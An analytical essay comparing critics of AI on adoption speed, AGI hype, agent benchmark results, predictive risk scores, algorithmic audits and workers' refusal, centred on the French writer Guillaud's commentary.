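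Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* is about how quickly AI will take effect. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and the years in which people learn to use those products and organisations adapt to them. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

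It is unclear whether Guillaud has reviewed either the book or the essay, but he has independently raised a similar doubt about speed. In his editorial on class, he asks in a subheading whether employees will use AI as intensively as programmers do, and answers "Pas si sûr !" ("Not so sure!"). He also complains there that AI is invading every tool without giving anyone a choice and that managers are in a frenzy to impose it. The two claims are compatible, because a company can buy licences for everyone in a week and still take years to find a good use for them.

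### Heaven on AGI, and what Guillaud added

The industry's largest promise is artificial general intelligence. Guillaud (2025), in *Intelligence artificielle générale*, relays an essay by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven in *MIT Technology Review*. The subtitle of Guillaud's article calls AGI "le délire complotiste de la tech" (the tech industry's conspiracist delusion). By November 2026 the site's counter showed more than 10,000 views for the article, compared with a few hundred for Guillaud's articles from that autumn, though it had been online a year longer.

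Heaven says a conspiracy theory has to be flexible enough to survive failed predictions, promise a better future to those who discover a hidden truth, and offer rescue from the horrors of this world. He thinks AGI meets almost all of these conditions. He says Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg promoted the term when the idea was still close to a joke. Goertzel published a book and started a conference, Legg took the term to DeepMind, and in 2014 Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the subject respectable. Heaven concedes that AGI isn't exactly a conspiracy theory, and calls it a techno-utopian or techno-dystopian delusion.

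Guillaud reports the concession in the article but leaves it out of the title, where "techno-utopian" has become "conspiracist". He draws on Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic*, which attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a ban on superhuman AI. He also cites the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's idea that the imagined superintelligence behaves like a start-up that grows until it has eliminated its competitors. He writes in bold type that superintelligence evokes unbridled capitalism in the hands of neo-reactionaries more than anything else, an analysis he credits to Elisabeth Sandifer. The judgements that Yudkowsky's concepts are "specious" and that the book is a bestseller "despite its emptiness" are his own.

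The comparison with conspiracy theories helps explain why believers can keep moving the date of AGI's arrival. It is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive, since people can believe something true for bad reasons. The article's better point is that AGI has no precise, shared definition, but it goes too far in concluding that there can be no evidence about AGI and that debates over it are only clashes of world views. A vague question often contains narrower, testable ones, such as how much paid work an AI system can finish by itself.

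### Whether generative AI works

In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested this. They collected projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animation, product design and data analysis, and gave AI agents the same instructions and files. Human judges then decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

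This is a serious problem for *The AI Con*. In 2025 a reader could take the index as support for the book, because the agents failed at nearly everything. Thirteen months later the best of them matched professionals on two projects in five. On the book's jacket, the question of whether AI will replace all our jobs is answered "LOL". The new result doesn't show that it will, and the index covers only work that a person can do remotely from a written brief. But a manager who says that an agent can do some of a designer's commissions may now be telling the truth.

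Bender and Hanna's claim about understanding is harder to test. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. But when the other islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a stick. The story makes one claim that no score on freelance work can refute, which is that the octopus doesn't mean anything by its messages. It also makes a second claim, that the octopus will fail when a task is new and depends on the world. The index is evidence against extending this second claim to today's agents, although they are no longer much like the octopus, since developers also train them on images and on the results of their own actions.

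The dispute has divided the original critics. Bender, Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) calls this "an increasingly contested analogy" and notes that Bender and Mitchell each published an update to it in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view holds up better against the test, since they said from the start that generative AI was useful. Their claim that its effects will be slow is largely unaffected, because the index measures what agents can deliver, not how many clients buy it. Still, their argument is weakest for freelance work, because a client who wants a logo can give the next job to an agent, whereas a factory owner had to rebuild the factory to profit from electricity.

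Crawford's claims about labour and resources don't depend on the score. If better agents attract more customers, demand for chips and power will grow.

Guillaud has no single position on whether generative AI works. He has reported on a test in which models gradually ruined the documents they were editing, and if he wrote the review of *The AI Con*, he recommended a book that predicts AI will do most jobs badly. But the article about filmed workers is frightening only if the robots learn from them. Someone can believe that chatbots are unreliable now and that robots will eventually cut hair, but then "swindle" describes the marketing better than the technology.

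### Whether to keep the word

Bender would rather people name the specific kind of automation than call it "AI". Narayanan and Kapoor keep "AI" as a general term but distinguish between the technologies it covers. Crawford needs the broad term because mines, warehouses and data centres belong to one industry even when the programs have nothing in common.

Guillaud also keeps the term "AI", for reasons closest to Crawford's. In the editorial on class, he describes AI as "the ideology of the moment", a veil of neutrality and innovation over capitalism, imperialism and authoritarianism. An ideology can have one name even if it promotes many kinds of machines. But using a single term weakens his evidence, because he moves from opposition to data centres to irritation at Google's automatic answers and then to anger at managers who bury their staff in AI-written instructions, as if these were one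 conflict. A person may object to a data centre's noise and water use and still be happy with a chatbot. Asking which system is meant, as Bender does, would have helped here.

Guillaud is open to some distinctions. In his favourable review of Régnauld, he gives one heading to "la dérive moraliste" ("the drift into moralism") of technology's opponents and another to a democratic criticism of technology.

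### Predictions about people, and the human alternative

We can learn little about predictive AI from agents' progress on freelance projects. An agent designing a brochure has everything it needs in the brief, but whether a nine-year-old's family will face eviction depends on illnesses, layoffs and landlords' decisions that aren't in any file yet. Better software may get more out of the file, though it can't recover the missing information.

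In Speak and Regret's *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht objects that *AI Snake Oil* holds machines to the wrong standard. He argues that predictive AI should be compared with the people who decide now, and he thinks it usually does better. Human judgements, he says, are also inconsistent and biased, and they are nearly impossible to fix.

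Good evidence supports him. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model with New York judges deciding which defendants to hold before trial. In its simulation, the model could have cut the number in jail by up to 42% without more defendants failing to return to court, a result that a list of a model's errors alone does not rebut.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own material offers a third candidate besides the judge and the complex model, which is a formula with a few variables. If the complex model beats the judge but hardly beats the formula, any case for replacing the judge's hunch favours the formula, which costs almost nothing and which a defendant can check. A simulation also assumes that people will follow the score. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that after Kentucky required judges to consider one,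 releases before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges went back to their old habits. The pneumonia example applies whatever the model is compared with, because a model can predict deaths better than doctors do and still give fatal advice about whom to send home.

On this question Guillaud is close to Narayanan and Kapoor. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, recommends a post by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril as a "très bonne mise au point" (a very good clarification). Kayser-Bril argues that understandable models with few criteria are not necessarily less effective than black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their head. This matches Narayanan's 2019 finding and adds an explanation of why the snake oil still sells. It doesn't settle the French benefits case,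 where the claimants object to a model they can already read.

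## Audit, reform or refusal

A French claimant who objects to the CAF's score might want an outside expert to test it, a court to ban it, or the state to pay benefits that need less checking. The five books disagree about remedies in much the same way.

O'Neil has the most faith in testing. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, she calls for audits of influential models, stronger laws on credit and discrimination, and an oath in which data scientists promise not to overstate what their models can do. She also founded ORCAA, a company that audits algorithms for clients.

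Eubanks also offers an oath for designers, but only as a stopgap. They would ask whether a tool gives poor people more control over their lives, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it targeted people who aren't poor. Her lasting remedy is a political movement led by poor people and cash aid with few conditions, which would leave software much less to check.

Crawford closes *Atlas of AI* with a call for a "politics of refusal". She doubts that ethics codes will restrain the companies that write them, and she wants campaigners on labour, climate, race and privacy to act together. In her view, they should ask why anyone needs a given system before discussing how to improve it.

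Bender and Hanna want readers to recognise hype, make fun of it and push back at work and in daily life. They recommend organising when people can't refuse alone. Bender told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that laws protecting workers' right to organise are "a really important kind of AI regulation".

Narayanan and Kapoor want buyers of predictive AI to demand strong evidence from sellers, and governments to repair the overstretched institutions that are tempted to buy it. For AI in general they recommend "resilience", meaning measures that help whatever the technology turns out to do, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against hacking. They oppose confining powerful models to a few companies.

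Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest partial lotteries, which would choose at random among qualified candidates when there are too few places. In 2017, France's old university admissions platform used a cruder lottery for places in oversubscribed courses such as sports science, and the resulting anger helped the government replace the platform with Parcoursup. That lottery took little account of marks, so it isn't quite what Narayanan and Kapoor propose, but it shows how badly families can take a random result even when nobody has a fairer way to choose between candidates.

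### How an audit works

On 3 December 2026 Guillaud published "Auditer l'IA", a review of *Auditing AI*, a short book from MIT Press. Its eleven authors include the computer scientists Karrie Karahalios and Christian Sandvig and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. They define an audit as a rigorous, systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or norms that apply to an AI system. So an auditor needs measurements and a standard, which may come from the law, the seller's promises or what users can reasonably expect.

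Auditors don't always need to see the program. They can feed it test cases and compare the results, as researchers studying job discrimination do when they send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They can also compare a system's past predictions with what happened afterwards.

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, audited the Compas reoffending score. It obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and searched court records for new charges filed in the following two years. Among people with no new charge, Compas had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

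Guillaud summarises the finding as a tendency to rate more white than Black defendants as low-risk. He leaves out the step that made the investigation an audit, which was to compare the scores of people who had no new charge. A gap in scores across all defendants might reflect different rates of later arrest, but a gap within this group means the scores were wrong more often for one race than the other.

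The company behind Compas replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants. Both sides could be right. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. A score flags 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend. A flag therefore indicates the same risk in both groups. But the score wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 40%, compared with 120 of 700 in the second, or 17%.

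When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be equally reliable for both and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. The auditor has to decide which standard matters more, and can't settle that by measurement. The CAF's score raises the same problem. It might pass an audit of whether it finds errors but fail one of whether it spreads the burden of checks fairly.

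### Guillaud's reservation

Guillaud writes that auditing has become the main tool of AI regulation everywhere. He fears that it will become the only one, and that it will lose force as people use it more.

The book presents its historical examples as proof that audits secure fairness and matter to democracy. Guillaud disagrees, writing in bold type that one could draw "un tout autre constat" (a quite different conclusion) from the same examples, since audits are difficult, take a long time and cost the companies at fault very little. He would still keep them as "la moins pire" (the least bad) solution until someone finds a better one.

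His best evidence is Facebook. In 2016 ProPublica bought a housing advertisement that excluded people Facebook had classed as having an "affinity" with Black, Hispanic or Asian Americans, and Facebook approved it within fifteen minutes. Journalists and researchers kept finding discrimination, despite the company's repeated claims that it had solved the problem. The company did not settle with the US Justice Department until 2022, for about $115,000.

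Guillaud calls the sum derisory, and for Facebook it was. But it was the maximum penalty under the federal housing law, so the weakness lay in the law rather than the audits. As Guillaud acknowledges, the settlement also made Facebook drop one of its targeting tools and submit to regular independent audits. One could fairly answer that these changes matter more than the fine.

Another of their examples supports them more than Guillaud's retelling suggests. American Airlines ran Sabre, an early computer reservation system that travel agents used for many airlines, and made it favour American's own flights. Guillaud writes that regulators ended up banning the system. In fact, they banned the biased display in 1984 and made the owners of such systems disclose how they ranked flights. Sabre stayed in business, but evidence of bias had led to a general rule that changed the product.

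The authors open with the allocation of donated kidneys, where doctors and patients keep checking the formula for disparities by age, sex, region and ethnic origin, and revise it as medicine changes. This is probably their best answer to Guillaud. An audit is effective when the people who receive the results can change the system, and patients had some of that power before the system existed. In SSIR's extract from *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a plan to give kidneys to the people likely to live longest with them. Consultation with patients and doctors showed that it would reward people for letting their kidneys fail young. Narayanan and Kapoor say the designers abandoned prediction. This is slightly overstated, because since 2014 the American system has used a much simpler estimate, based on age, years on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants, to decide who gets priority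 for the best fifth of kidneys.

Guillaud is right about the trend in regulation. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* traces how audits went from a research method to a legal duty under the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The European law requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company can use a mild report to deflect further questions. Any firm that audits for paying clients, including O'Neil's, has this conflict of interest.

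Outsiders don't have that conflict, but they depend on access that a company can withdraw. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising.

His fear that audits will become the only way to control AI looks exaggerated for Europe, where the AI Act bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, even if a system passes an audit.

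### Who can refuse

Bender and Hanna's favourite example of resistance is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which lasted 148 days. Hanna also told Hendrix about journalists at Ziff Davis and Law360 whose unions had won contract terms on generative AI, and about public employees in Pennsylvania who had set up a technology committee. The result in Hollywood was closer to control than to refusal, because a writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require it.

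Hanna acknowledged that organising has limits, since few American workers belong to a union and data workers are scattered across countries with very different labour laws. Hanna didn't know whether workers' organising would burst the AI bubble, but thought it had been among the most effective checks in places without regulation.

Guillaud doesn't dispute any of this, and his reporting adds further difficulties. Under the subheading "Impossible de refuser…" ("Impossible to refuse"), he relays a *Bloomberg* investigation into workers around New Delhi who sort packaging, sew shoes or weld steel with smartphones strapped to their foreheads. They appreciate the extra pay but don't always know what the recordings are for. In the same article he describes contractors in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines who remotely steer American warehouse robots for 5 to 20 dollars an hour. Workers who need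 the extra pay and don't know why they are being filmed are in no position to negotiate over AI as a screenwriter with a strong union can.

People who depend on the state have even less choice. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the *AI Snake Oil* extract that a job applicant can avoid an employer who uses AI, but nobody can opt out when a government uses it. A benefit claimant who refuses to be scored has to give up the benefit. In such cases only a court, a legislature or the officials who run the programme can refuse, and the tool may still be used elsewhere. Maryland refused to let the insurer Allstate set prices with a model that would have hit older customers hardest. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the company uses the tool in at least ten other states.

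### Does support for AI follow class?

In "IA : un conflit de classe", the editorial of 15 October 2026, Guillaud explains the resistance by social position. He writes that supporters of AI belong "presque exclusivement" (almost exclusively) to the highest occupational groups, "to the point of caricature". Just before this, he admits that he can be a little binary, a caveat that deserves to be taken seriously because his first source is what he has noticed in his own circles.

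He also cites a good deal of press coverage. Audiences have booed speakers who praised AI. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Americans' hostility to the AI industry may be the only thing growing faster than the industry itself, and a poll found AI bosses even less popular than their data centres. In *Le Monde diplomatique*, Pierre Rimbert attributes the revolt to growing inequality, surveillance and indifference to the environment. This coverage shows that many people dislike AI, but it offers little evidence about whether they are poorer than the people who like it.

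One article that Guillaud cites twice points the other way. Its headline in *Le Monde* refers to "ces cadres qui vivent mal l'injonction d'utiliser l'IA", managers and professionals who resent being told to use AI. "Cadres" are the top salaried category in French statistics, so these unhappy employees are near the top of the workforce. A week earlier, Guillaud had relayed Horwath's essay about well-paid technology workers losing faith in their careers.

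Survey data give some support to a weaker form of the thesis. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults whether they supported the development of AI. Support was 59% in households earning more than 100,000 dollars a year and 33% in those earning less than 30,000. Among university graduates it was 57%, and among people with no more than a high-school education 29%. The class difference is large, but a third of the poorest respondents were in favour and about two in five of the richest were not, so it is much smaller than "almost exclusively" implies. The survey is also American and older than ChatGPT, which makes it limited evidence about the French offices Guillaud has in mind.

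The Gallup survey Guillaud cites in his editorial covered only nearby data centres, so these figures don't contradict it. A survey about AI in general would have suited his purposes better.

In his last subheading, he offers a more promising version of the argument, that the lower people's social rank, the more responsibility they bear for what AI produces. This version separates people who can impose a tool from people who have to answer for its mistakes. It would explain why the "cadres" are unhappy, since many of them take orders about AI as well as give them. It is also easier to test, because a survey could ask employees whether they chose the software they use and who gets blamed when it is wrong.

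### Better systems, fewer systems or different owners

Guillaud's review of Ben Green's *Algorithmic Realism* seems at first to favor building better systems. Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, wrote the book as a manual for data scientists. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, Green (2026) explains that data scientists learn to judge an algorithm by its mathematical properties but should judge it by "the impacts it generates in practice". Hendrix (2026) writes in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* that accuracy scores and fairness metrics matter less to Green than what a system does once people use it.

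Green learned this from his own projects. In Memphis, he helped build a tool to find housing worth renovating. Guillaud reports that the city dropped it after the developers left, and Green adds that the city didn't have the money to act on its results. He also worked on an algorithm meant to prevent shootings, but police forces used similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of helping them. An auditor who checked only accuracy could have approved both tools.

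The Boston project went better. The emergency services wanted ambulances to arrive faster. Green studied the calls and found that many came from people who needed social services more than urgent medical care, including homeless people and drug users. These calls were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods and peaked in the late afternoon and early evening. The city created a special team to handle them, which gave those people more suitable help and freed ambulances for emergencies. Data analysis was essential, but it led the city to a new team and a work schedule instead of the obvious answer, an algorithm to position ambulances.

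Guillaud clearly approves of the Boston solution. He remarks in an aside that calculations are faulty more often than not, and Green, who builds them, likewise says that these tools "mostly fail to deliver on their promises". They differ only in emphasis. Green addresses data scientists and wants them to work differently, while Guillaud writes for the people who are affected by the results.

In the class editorial, where he complains about AI that nobody chose, he sounds more as if he wants fewer systems. He has also told his readers about a toolkit from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, for opposing data-centre projects. He objects most to compulsion, and an off switch would meet part of that objection without removing any system.

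Ownership bothers him just as much, but he has less to propose. In his review of Kaplan's essay, Guillaud writes that people now rent their powers of expression from others. In July 2026 he published an article titled "Il nous faut mieux prendre en compte l'économie politique de l'IA" ("We need to take better account of the political economy of AI"). Public ownership, payment to writers and the break-up of large firms could all address the problem he describes in the Kaplan review, but they would have very different effects. Payment, for example, would compensate writers but leave the same companies in charge.

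Together, these articles favour fewer imposed systems, with audits and better design for those that remain. If the CAF followed Green's method, for example, it would begin by asking claimants and inspectors why payments go wrong. If the main cause is that people misreport incomes that change every few months, simpler rules and accurate forms will prevent mistakes that a score can only find later. The pre-filled income declaration was a reform of this kind, and inspectors do not have to visit households to find the errors it prevents.
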